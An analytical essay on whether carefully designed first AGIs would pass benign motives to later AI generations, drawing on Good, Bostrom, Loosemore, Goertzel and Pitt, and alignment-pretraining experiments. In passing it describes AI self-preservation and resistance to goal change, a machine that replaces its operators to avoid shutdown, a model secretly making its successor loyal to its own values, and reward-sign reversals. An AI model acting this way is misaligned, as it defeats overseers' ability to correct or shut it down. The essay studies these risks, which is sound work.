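# Can carefully designed first AGIs keep later AGIs from becoming malevolent?

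## What exactly is the claim, and what counts as a malevolent machine?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. Designing AI systems is intellectual work, so writers on the subject have expected since the 1950s that such machines would design further machines, and that people would eventually no longer be involved. One fear is that some later machine will turn on humanity. Most people's picture of this comes from the *Terminator* films, in which Skynet, a military computer network, becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war.

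Some authors think that careful design of the first AGIs can all but rule out malevolent ones later. The builders of the first AGIs choose what those systems aim at. If they build a system that cares about people, it has no reason to stop caring or to build a system that doesn't care, so its good motives should pass to each later generation. A malevolent AGI like Skynet could then arise only outside this lineage, and if the first AGIs' descendants are everywhere by that time, there may be nothing outside it to produce one.

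A few terms make this easier to examine. The *first AGIs* are the earliest systems to reach the level just described, while their designers are still human. A *successor* is a later system that an earlier AI designed, trained or substantially helped to build, and the word also covers a modified version of the earlier system itself. A *lineage* is a chain of systems in which each is the successor of the one before. The argument then has five premises:

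1. Designers can give the first AGIs benign motives.
2. Those systems will want to keep the motives they have.
3. They can pass these motives on to more capable successors, over many generations.
4. No separate lineage with other motives arises.
5. Whatever can still go wrong has a tiny probability.

The argument needs all of premises 1 to 4. If one of them fails, we lose the reason for thinking that there will never be a malevolent machine, though it doesn't follow that there will be one. Premise 5 is a claim about probability, and it is the only basis for the word "vanishingly" in "vanishingly unlikely".

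### Origins of the argument

The worry is older than the proposed remedy. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced it to Samuel Butler and Alan Turing. In 1863, Butler urged people to destroy every machine before machines became the superior race, and in 1951, Turing expected machines to take control at some stage.

The remedy appears in a research report by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing. Good (1959) predicted that a machine capable of designing a better one would set off an "explosion", after which machines would handle all the problems of science and technology. He thought the outcome would be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines dealt with the situation, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. This advice expresses premise 1, but Good did not explain how to follow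 it.

Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better one that would replace it, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also wanted the world to end up with only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built one each, he thought, the two would presumably decide to join together. His case for what is here premise 4 (no rival lineage) rests entirely on that assumption, for which he gave little argument. To the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, he answered that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. Premise 2 likewise needs "want" only in this behavioural sense, which describes what a system's behaviour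 steers towards, whether or not the system feels anything.

The widely cited version comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He stated docility as a condition and did not predict that the machine would meet it, let alone its descendants. He also wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles. This is a problem for premise 3, because someone who cannot guess how the next generation will work cannot say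 what would carry a motive into it. Good also noted that a machine unwilling to build its own replacement could gradually improve itself out of all recognition, so "successor" has to include modified versions of the same system.

By 1970 Good had given up on the off switch as a safeguard. In a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, he pointed out that a clever machine could recommend who should operate it and later replace those operators with robots, so people would have to monitor its "motivation".

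Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated this concern as a design problem. He defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans and by all systems beyond that point, perhaps far beyond. He ruled out any solution that works only because the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, since it would fail in the long run, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force. Safety therefore has to depend on the AI's motives at every later level of ability. Ideally, he wrote, an AI would redesign itself if a later researcher found a better philosophy of friendliness than its programmers had. This complicates the idea of passing motives on, because a lineage of such AIs would revise its principles while staying faithful to its makers' purpose.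 Copying a mistaken goal without error would satisfy premise 3 but turn out badly.

The most compact argument for premise 2 is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He supposed that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, has friendliness as its top goal. The system always judges its options by their consequences for the goals it has at the time. If its top goal is X, and changing its goal to Y would make X less likely, it will not rationally make the change. This tendency is usually called goal preservation. So a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly, or at least, in his more careful wording, will not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness.

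The word "deliberately" limits the argument, which does not cover changes that nobody chose, known as *value drift*, or a successor that the system builds in good faith but misjudges. Bostrom also required the system to have a definite, explicitly stated goal structure with a clearly identified top goal. Humans have competing drives and may have no top goal at all, so the reasoning need not apply to them. Bostrom took this as a reason to build superintelligence with such a structure. He also thought that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rivals and could thwart any attempt to stop it, which would make premise 4 true through power alone.

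In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) reaches an optimistic conclusion by a different argument. He expects the first AI agents to be knowledgeable, perhaps, but poor at making and carrying out plans. People will therefore notice bad behaviour while the machines are still too inept to do much damage, and can correct it much as parents correct a child, with the advantage that they can rewrite the machine's code. He also expects AI agents to restrain the occasional unfriendly one as they grow more capable. This argument supports premise 1 and, to some extent, premise 4, but it depends on AI agents improving slowly enough for people to correct them repeatedly.

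*Will computers revolt?*, a 2019 paper in the journal *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*, states the claim most plainly. Charles J. Simon, a developer of computer hardware and software, adapted it from his book. He wrote that AGIs need goals about being pleasant, useful and safe, and that those which do not achieve such goals "will be excluded from future AGI generations". In his account, human minders exclude them at first. Later the machines take over this task, because a rogue system endangers other AGIs too and so gives them a motive to hunt it down and destroy it along with all its backups.

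Simon relies on selection from outside and Bostrom on the machine's own reasoning, and the two mechanisms are in tension. A system that guards its goals as Bostrom describes has a reason to resist replacement by a design with different goals. Simon assumes that developers will drop any system that resists replacement because they will find it a nuisance. The whole argument therefore requires machines that keep their good motives but give up their bad ones.

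None of these authors defends all five premises or quantifies premise 5. Agar says only that AI research raises the risk of extinction by an unfriendly superintelligence "from zero to low". The AI researcher Richard Loosemore makes a fuller case for premise 1, arguing from a particular design for the motivation system.

### Malevolence and the other ways to do harm

A machine is *malevolent*, as the term is used here, if harming people is one of its aims rather than a side effect of pursuing them. Skynet is the usual example. Yudkowsky noted that twenty futurists would define friendly behaviour in twenty different ways, but he treated Skynet as a case beyond dispute.

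*Indifferent harm* comes from a system that pursues some other aim and gives people too little weight. The classic illustration is Bostrom's superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. Without hating anyone, it begins to turn the Earth, and then growing regions of space, into paperclip factories. Agar compares its attitude to that of a person who sprays insecticide on the ants on a kitchen bench.

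In an *accident*, a system with an acceptable purpose does damage through a malfunction or a mistaken belief. Agar imagines a floor-cleaning robot with a programming glitch that makes it seek out and ram human-sized objects. An engineer can find and remove the glitch.

In *misuse*, the harmful aim belongs to a person. In Simon's mad-man scenario, a despot or a corporation gets hold of the first powerful AGIs and uses them to take over the world, more probably by swaying opinion and manipulating markets than by armed conflict. He considers this more dangerous than the peaceful scenario but thinks the danger lasts only for the first few AGI generations, because properly programmed later machines would refuse. AI researchers call a system *aligned* if it pursues what its designers or users intend, or acts within limits they would endorse. The despot's machine may be perfectly aligned in the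 narrow sense of doing what its user intends, so alignment in that sense does not prevent misuse.

HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a borderline case because it turns on the crew to preserve itself. HAL intends the harm, but only as a means, and would stop once the crew was no longer a threat, so the case belongs with indifferent harm. How a machine came to have an aim is also a separate matter from what the aim is. Bostrom's paperclip maker exists because well-meaning programmers made a big mistake, but once it is running its behaviour is deliberate, since it does exactly what its goal requires.

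Premise 1 is much easier to believe if "benign" means only "does not aim at harm" than if it means "gives people the weight they ought to have". A machine is malevolent only if harming people is among its aims. Few developers would give it that aim on purpose, and a careless mistake in a goal seems more likely to leave people out than to make them a target. But designers can make a machine indifferent just by forgetting something or describing it badly.

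Premises 2 and 3 apply equally to good and bad motives. Bostrom wrote that a paperclip maker would resist any attempt to alter its goal, and a friendly system would stay friendly for the same reason. If inheritance works as well as the argument requires, a design mistake in the first AGIs, or a despot's instructions to them, will pass to their descendants as reliably as benevolence would.

Simon's paper illustrates how unsafe machines can be without being malevolent. He dismisses the idea of a machine that wakes up and attacks its creators. But he concedes that AGIs "might just not care" about disease, famine and drought, that their solutions to human problems could be much more unpleasant than ours, and that in the far future the machines will remove the small number of people who are incapable of being constructive. He answers yes to the question in his title, in the sense that he says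 computers will become the dominant intelligence on the planet.

### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Some scientists reject the Terminator scenario without relying on careful design. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two went together in our ancestors. Among primates, intelligence helped individuals gain rank and so reproduce. But intelligence, they say, is only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and it no more generates a wish to dominate than horns do. Natural selection gave animals the instinct to survive. AI systems never went through it, so they had no need to evolve that instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

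Zador and LeCun draw their supporting evidence from animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. They conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. These few cases are suggestive and do not amount to a systematic comparison across species, but the argument strictly needs only to show that a mind can be intelligent without striving for rank, and they do show that.

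The standard reply accepts this but denies that it makes anyone safe, because a machine can do harm without a drive to dominate. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the theory behind this reply, the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* uses the same point against people who expect a very intelligent machine to be moral simply because it is intelligent. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so intelligence guarantees neither good motives nor bad ones. The paperclip maker has no interest in rank. It takes over the Earth because the Earth contains useful material, and it may remove people because they are in the way or might interfere. Agar quotes Yudkowsky's line that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but has other uses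 for your atoms.

Both camps hold that intelligence and goals are separate things and that the goals have to come from somewhere. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, which assumes that people can set the goals they mean to set. Their opponents doubt this assumption, and evidence about elephants cannot settle it. Zador and LeCun also see real risks in AI, including weaponization by bad actors, failures in life-critical applications and economic disruption. They allow that a third world war might be fought by armies of superintelligent robots under human command. They argue only against malevolence that arises by itself. Their argument does not address misuse or accidents, and it addresses indifferent harm only if premise 1 is true in the demanding sense.

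### How present models are made

Bostrom's 2003 argument assumed a machine with an explicit top goal. Developers build today's leading systems differently, starting with a large neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. In *pretraining*, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no settled character. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as how a helpful assistant answers questions and which requests it refuses. In *reinforcement learning*, a person, another model or an automatic test scores the model's attempts at tasks, and an algorithm makes the kinds of behaviour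 that scored well more frequent.

No one in this process writes down a top goal that the finished model must consult. Developers today choose the texts, the examples and the scores, and whatever aims the model ends up with are a by-product of millions of small adjustments. Which aims a model acquires from its scores is an empirical question, whereas Simon thought it obvious that a learning system's behaviour is entirely the consequence of the goals its makers give it. So we cannot simply assume the condition that Bostrom attached to his argument for premise 2. Zador and LeCun's evolutionary argument also loses some of its force, because although no model has been through natural selection, models learn from texts written by people who are products of it, and those texts are full of rivalry and ambition.

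The argument also draws a sharp line between human and machine designers. Good pictured people designing the first machine and machines designing later ones. Yet he also expected that, until the first one existed, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines working very closely together. Simon gives an example from chip design. Engineers already use computers to design and simulate new processors, and when a computer tries thousands of possible designs and selects the best, people still claim the insight as their own. He expects that claim to gradually lose its relevance as thinking machines take over the process. If AI systems do much of the work on the first AGIs, premise 1 will already depend in part on the motives of those AI systems.

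## Can the first AGIs be built so that benign motives are stable?

To satisfy premise 1, designers have to give a machine benign motives and make those motives robust enough to survive bugs, damaged parts and unforeseen situations. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argued that a suitable design would achieve both, and that even an unsuitable one would end up safe.

Loosemore was answering stories in which a machine built by well-meaning people does something appalling. In the story that gives his paper its title, programmers tell a superintelligent machine to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. In Muehlhauser's version, the machine rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces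 and later filled the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. These machines do harm through indifference rather than malevolence, so Loosemore was defending premise 1 in its demanding sense.

### Explicit goals and weak constraints

Loosemore thinks these stories sound plausible only because the people who tell them have one kind of machine in mind, which he calls a *Canonical Logical AI*. It stores its knowledge as symbols, each standing for something definite in the world, and joins them into statements with degrees of truth. Its goals are also statements of this kind. It breaks each goal into subgoals, uses a *utility function* to score how desirable every possible state of the world is, and picks the actions with the highest expected score. Bostrom's superintelligence with a clearly stated top goal is an example.

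Loosemore's alternative is a *Swarm Relaxation Intelligence*. Its basic elements need not stand for anything in particular, and each has some active machinery inside it, so the behaviour of the whole depends on how many of them interact. *Weak constraints* link the elements. Each constraint favours some combinations of states over others without ruling anything out. The elements keep adjusting until they satisfy as many constraints as they can, a process called "relaxation". For example, someone reading a smudged word uses the shape of each letter, the length of the word and the sense of the sentence, none of which is decisive, and settles on the word that fits best overall.

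Loosemore expects such a machine's motives to work the same way as its thinking. No single instruction, such as "maximize happiness", would override everything else. If the machine considered putting people in jars, it would take into account that they object, that the plan needs force and resembles imprisonment, and that it conflicts with nearly everything people have ever said about a good life. Its values would draw on a lot of context and rely much less on what he calls "single-point-of-failure encoding of goals and motivation".

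Loosemore argues that this kind of design can work by counting examples. Nobody has built a logical AI with general intelligence, but there were about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences when he wrote, if human minds are of this kind, as he believes. This is a reasonable argument for the design's power but a weak one for its safety, since the seven billion include murderers and tyrants. His mailing-list post *Safety of human-like motivation systems* addressed this by proposing an AGI with the stability of human motives but without the specific modules, mainly selfishness and aggression, that make people dangerous. Such a machine might well be safer than a person, but it would differ from the seven billion working examples, and we don't know whether the rest of human motivation stays stable without those modules.

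Loosemore had described the underlying idea years earlier. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (2005), he wrote of an intelligence with an underlying motivational system that determines what it feels compelled to do, with curiosity as the default. He also proposed building small cognitive systems with different motivational systems, letting them interact in simple virtual worlds and studying how stable they were. A critic quotes this proposal in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, a reply on the same mailing list, and complains that Loosemore had singled out a small clique with an outdated approach and generalised from it to all AI research. The experiment would have provided useful evidence, but the 2014 paper reports no results of this kind and relies only on reasoning.

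### Would a badly designed machine repair itself?

Loosemore's boldest claim is that the disaster stories about logical machines need a hidden assumption, which he calls the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*. Once a machine that follows this doctrine reaches a conclusion, it cannot consider that its reasoning might be wrong, whatever the evidence. When the programmers protest that the dopamine drip is obviously a mistake, the machine has to answer that it doesn't care.

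Loosemore argues that an intelligent machine would know it is fallible. It would know that its abstract symbols have unclear meanings, that new information can overturn old knowledge, that its probabilities contain errors, and that engineers may still be revising its reasoning methods. It would also know that it has to cut its calculations short for lack of time and memory, and that the result can depend on where it stops. Yet it would have to act as if it were infallible. Loosemore considers this contradiction so glaring that no superintelligence could tolerate it. The machine would look for a way out, and the best one would be to redesign itself to take as much context into account as possible, which would make it a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. While doing so, it would put the code that checks its plans against its makers' intentions in the most secure place it could find. He concludes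 that even the worst-designed logical AI will never become one of the monsters in the stories.

A reader later asked him what would happen if designers got the friendly part only 90 per cent right. He answered that everything depends on the details of the motivation system, but his feeling as a designer was that beyond a certain point the system stabilizes itself, because it understands its own limitations and tries to correct them. He called this a preliminary answer. He also said he was keeping most of the design private, since the mechanisms that made it safe would also make it very powerful. That may be responsible, but it means others can't check whether such a point exists or where it lies.

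His critics deny that the machine in the stories contradicts itself. They say that doubting one's reasoning means doubting what is true, whereas the dopamine machine's problem is its goal. It can understand the programmers perfectly and correctly conclude that they meant something else by "happiness" and now regret what they wrote. This gives it no reason to stop, because its goal is to bring about the states that its utility function scores highly, and nobody made it care what the programmers meant. Similarly, people know that the sex drive evolved because it led to offspring, yet they use contraception without feeling that they have made an error.

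Timing makes this worse. A superintelligent machine might work out what its makers wanted better than they could, but they have to write or train the first version before that understanding exists. That first version determines what the later one will do with the understanding. If it has no concern for its makers' intentions, greater intelligence will only help the machine understand more exactly how it falls short of them, without giving it a motive to change.

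Loosemore and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about adding such a concern as a separate check. Yudkowsky thought it an extremely good idea for the machine to compare its code with its programmers' intentions, but warned that a machine told to maximise their satisfaction might find it easier to rewire their brains. Loosemore found this odd, because a machine that has to ask before it acts would have asked the programmers before operating on them. He has a point, because Yudkowsky's example shows a flaw in telling a machine to maximise satisfaction, not in requiring it to ask first. But Yudkowsky's more general warning still applies, because someone has to specify what counts as asking, as an honest question and as a free answer, and can get that wrong too.

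Loosemore has answered the charge that the machine simply doesn't care by saying that his critics keep describing a logical AI, whose goal is isolated from everything else it knows. In a swarm system, he says, the concept of friendliness is a cluster of weak constraints tied to the rest of the machine's knowledge. If the machine understands that psychological manipulation involves deception, and that deception is connected with harm, then manipulation counts as unfriendly even if no programmer mentioned it. He has also argued that a machine capable of ignoring such a gross error would have made similar errors throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

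Loosemore's critics can accept much of what he says about swarm systems. If designers build a machine whose motives respond to everything it understands about what they meant, they have solved most of the problem. The critics disagree with him about whether good understanding produces such motives or designers have to build them in. His argument about errors during development doesn't resolve this disagreement. False beliefs about the world make a machine fail at its tasks, which puts constant pressure on it to correct them. A wrong goal doesn't create the same pressure, because a machine with true beliefs can have one and still succeed at every task along the way.

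I think the critics are right about the self-repair of logical machines. Such a machine could accept every limitation on Loosemore's list, but it would then estimate expected utility more cautiously while keeping the same utility function. Self-repair in his sense requires a machine already motivated to do what its makers intended, and premise 1 was supposed to provide that motive. This objection doesn't affect his case for machines that start out with benign motives spread over many constraints, which deserves a closer look.

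### Why many constraints could make failure rare

Loosemore gives no figures, but arithmetic shows why a design like his could be extremely reliable. Suppose a machine's good conduct depends on 1,000 constraints, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong in a given situation, and the machine behaves badly only if at least half are wrong at once. If it relied on a single goal with the same error rate, it would behave badly one time in ten.

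*Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that the average of *n* independent quantities, each between 0 and 1, exceeds its expected value by *t* or more. That chance is at most exp(−2*nt*²). Here *n* is 1,000. The expected share of wrong constraints is 0.1 and disaster starts at 0.5, so *t* is 0.4. The bound is exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.16) = exp(−320), or about 10⁻¹³⁹. The exact probability is smaller, about 4 × 10⁻²²⁴.

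A probability this small would justify the word "vanishingly" even for a machine that searches a huge number of plans and might find one that happens to fool its constraints. With 10⁵⁰ plans, the chance that any of them fools half the constraints is at most 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻¹³⁹, or 10⁻⁸⁹.

All of these figures assume that the constraints fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that makes most of the constraints wrong together. The total probability of failure is then 0.001 + 0.999 × 10⁻¹³⁹, which is effectively 1 in 1,000. Adding constraints shrinks only the second term, so even with a million of them the total is still effectively 1 in 1,000.

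Milder dependence also greatly weakens the protection that comes from having many constraints. If the 1,000 constraints fall into ten blocks of 100, and the constraints in each block are right or wrong together, the machine in effect has only ten constraints. The chance that at least five of the ten blocks are wrong is about 1 in 610.

Yudkowsky's smiley faces show how such a fault could arise. If engineers replaced his single face recogniser with a thousand and trained them all on the same photographs, all thousand might make the same mistake about microscopic smiley faces, because the photographs contain none. A false assumption shared by the whole design team would have a similar effect, as would a bug in the program that scores the machine's behaviour during training, or a thief who retrains the entire system. The motivational layer that Loosemore described in 2005 could be another common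 cause, if everything above it takes its direction from it.

Loosemore argued that a cosmic ray striking the motivation module would be very unlikely to leave the machine with violent motives, just as one would be very unlikely to give you a fully functional third arm. The comparison is persuasive about malevolence, because a working drive to hurt people is an organised structure and random damage rarely builds one. But damage can remove an arm much more easily than it can add one, and a machine could become indifferent to people just by losing its concern for them. Spreading that concern over many parts protects it against independent faults such as cosmic ray strikes, but not against a mistake that was in all the parts from the start.

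A designer who claims that the risk is vanishingly small has to show that a single cause is equally unlikely to defeat all the constraints at once, and the number of constraints is not evidence of that.

### Goertzel and Pitt's attempt to bias the odds

The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who were developing an open-source AGI project called OpenCog, set themselves a more modest aim. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, wrote that no method is likely to guarantee friendly behaviour from machines far more intelligent than we are. A proof would need a formal definition of friendliness, which moral philosophers have never managed to supply, and perhaps a formal description of the physical world as well. They looked instead for ways to make friendly systems significantly more likely than unfriendly ones, and proposed nine:

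1. Build the system so that it can acquire several kinds of ethical knowledge, including remembered cases, empathy, habits and explicit reasoning.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction with people, in lessons suited to its stage of development.
3. Give it a stable goal system with a clear hierarchy.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link it tightly to the "Global Brain", their name for people, computers and the internet taken together, so that a wide range of people can teach it.
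6. Help people with opposed views to work out shared values that could guide its goals.
7. Create a community of AGIs that can correct a member that goes astray.
8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, at a measured pace.
9. Start serious AGI development early, while slower computers and cruder tools still hold back its progress.

Their third method goes against Loosemore's advice. They want the system to derive its subgoals from explicit top goals, which would also govern a significant share of its activity, because they don't trust human-like motivation in a powerful machine. They point out that people are often unethical, and that those who gain great power without oversight often abuse it. Much of human empathy also grows out of having a body and parents, so nobody can predict how human-like motives would behave in a robot or a text interface. This is a serious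 problem for Loosemore's plan to copy human motivation and leave out the bad parts.

The two designs are more alike than they first appear. Goertzel and Pitt would embed each top goal in a network of related concepts, so that if the goal were lost, those concepts might still steer the system in much the same direction. They also admit that a machine with an explicit goal system may not pursue the goals written in it, because its other processes may interfere.

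Several of the nine methods are useful against common-cause failure because they differ in kind. A mistake in the explicit goals need not affect what the system learned from remembered cases, and people with different views are less likely to share a blind spot than a single team. The community of AGIs is a less reliable safeguard. Goertzel and Pitt want its members to share roughly similar ethics, and if the members also share a design, one flaw may affect all of them. Goertzel and Pitt add that the community offers no protection against a member that suddenly becomes far more intelligent while its ethics change.

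They also say that it seems impossible to estimate how much the nine methods would change the odds. So even if all nine work, they support premise 1 as a reasonable hope but don't support the claim in premise 5 that the remaining risk is tiny.

### How far present networks resemble Loosemore's design

Loosemore expected his approach to grow out of *connectionism*, the study of intelligence in networks of simple connected units, and today's neural networks belong to that tradition. Their knowledge and dispositions are spread over billions of weights, most of which have no clear meaning individually, and nobody writes a top goal into them. In these respects they resemble his swarm systems much more than his logical ones, and they poorly fit the old picture of a machine that takes a badly worded goal literally.

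They also differ from what Loosemore described. He wanted elements with active machinery inside them, but the units of an ordinary network each perform a simple fixed calculation. A typical language model computes each fragment of text by passing signals through its layers in order, without adjusting repeatedly until everything fits together. Models that write out long chains of reasoning can go back over their conclusions, which is a little closer to relaxation, but designers added that ability through training, and it isn't a built-in search for consistency.

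Developers train all of a network's weights with one algorithm, one body of data and a small number of scoring methods. A flaw in the data or the scores can therefore affect all of the weights, so spreading a motive over a billion of them doesn't produce a billion independent safeguards.

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, shares Loosemore's view that general intelligence will have to resemble the living kind, but he is much less optimistic. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that the most we can expect is *bounded alignment*, meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. In his view, a useful AGI needs autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning, which would also let it deceive and disobey. It will meet situations that nobody anticipated, and its values may change as it learns. Any "factory settings" for good behaviour could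 be diluted, or the machine could deliberately discard them. Loosemore expects a complex system with distributed motives to become stable, whereas Minai thinks such a system will drift if it keeps learning. Neither has measurements from a system that learns on its own for years.

Minai also criticises developers for teaching good behaviour only during fine-tuning, after pretraining has made the model highly capable. He compares this to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He wants training to include ethical principles from the beginning, so that they become part of the machine's character. Researchers have since tested a version of this idea.

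### Good examples in the training data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether the way people write about AI affects how a model behaves. Pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction about murderous computers, as well as research papers about deceptive AI. A model might learn from this text what AI systems are like, and behave that way when told it is an AI assistant.

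The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The first version learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most of the discussion of AI filtered out. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which other language models had written as news articles, research papers, stories and so on. In the third version's documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations chose the harmful action. In the fourth version's documents, they chose the good action, and the text explained why they had avoided the harmful one.

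To test the models, the team used 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one of them the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or it can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values, which is the choice on which premise 3 depends. The team wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios, drawn from articles and similar sources. They wrote none for the rest, drawn from textbooks, so as to see whether any effect would carry over. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

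| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Adding bad examples made only a modest difference, and none in the scenarios without matching documents. The drop from 40 to 6 per cent in those scenarios is the most encouraging result, because it suggests that the model learned a general disposition rather than just memorising answers.

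The team then gave all four models the same fine-tuning, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The original gap of 36 percentage points shrank to 25, so most of the benefit survived. Good examples worked nearly as well when models saw them only at the end of pretraining. Models that saw them throughout ended at 13.2 per cent after fine-tuning, and models that saw far fewer, right at the end, ended at 15.2 per cent. The method lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

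After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the ordinary one, which complicates the idea that a model simply keeps its early character. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, but they don't have a settled explanation. They also found that fine-tuning made the model trained on the good examples slightly worse.

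The experiment supports premise 1 in its modest form, since developers can shift a model's dispositions substantially with a small amount of well-chosen text, but it falls far short of showing that those dispositions would hold in an AGI. The models were small by present standards and answered single questions with two options, so the results show which answers they tend to pick, not how they would act with real power over a long task. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training with different random starting points, and they didn't use the reinforcement learning that leading developers rely on. A rate of 6 or 9 per cent on such questions is far from the figures that the arithmetic of independent constraints produces, though it isn't an estimate of the chance of a hostile AGI.

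The size of the effect is also evidence against independence. About 1 per cent of the training text changed the model's choices across thousands of scenarios, including many that the added documents didn't cover. If the model had separate safeguards for each scenario, one addition to its training text could hardly have changed so many answers. Here the influence was good, and it makes benign motives easier to instil than one might have feared, but a bad influence might spread in the same way. Tice and colleagues found that their method did not protect a model against *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a previously well-behaved model misbehave much more widely.

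## How could a system designed to be benign become hostile?

A machine that contains a detailed account of what people value already has most of the machinery it would need to be hostile, and a small error could make it work against those values. Loosemore compared a machine that acquires violent motives through random damage to a person who grows a working third arm, but this comparison assumes that the damage would have to build that machinery from nothing.

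### A reversed sign

A harmless version of this error has already occurred. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a language model to continue book passages in a positive, happy tone. People repeatedly picked the best of four continuations. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. To keep the text readable, the team also subtracted a penalty from this score, which grew as the output diverged from what the original model would have written.

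Let ρ(*y*) be the original model's probability of a continuation *y*, *r*(*y*) the continuation's score, and β the strength of the penalty. Perfect training would make the new probability of *y* proportional to ρ(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β). Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a cheerful sentence that scores 2 and a nasty one that scores −2, and β is 1. After this training, the cheerful sentence would be exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as the nasty one.

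While reorganising its code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the score. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals together left the model still favouring natural English. In the formula, *r*(*y*) became −*r*(*y*), which makes the nasty sentence 55 times as likely as the cheerful one. The team had told its raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

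The model had no aim of hurting anyone, and a rude text generator is far less dangerous than a hostile AGI. The episode is relevant because the training process worked well. It found the worst text as efficiently as it would have found the best, and the raters' instructions about what to avoid had supplied the target. Human monitoring is a good safeguard against errors that show up in training, while the system is still weak, and an optimist can argue that anyone awake would have stopped this one. Monitoring is a less convincing safeguard against a reversal in a capable system that is already at work and might not let anyone shut it down.

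### Keeping a design away from its opposite

In the wiki article *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (last updated in 2017), Yudkowsky turned this concern into a design principle. He calls a risk *hyperexistential* if the outcome would be worse than a quick death for everyone. Suppose programmers build an AGI that maximises V, a function that scores every possible future exactly as human values would. This would satisfy premise 1 perfectly. But that machine differs by only a minus sign from one that maximises −V, and the future that scores highest on −V is the worst one possible for us.

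The error is so dangerous because V is precise. A paperclip maker with a reversed sign would try to get rid of paperclips, which might be bad for people but would not specifically aim at their suffering. A machine can aim at the worst possible future only if it can identify that future, and V contains the information needed to do so. Yudkowsky adds that an AGI that gives in to threats would have a similar problem. The most effective threat against it would be to bring about the future that V ranks lowest, so other agents would have a reason to prepare that future.

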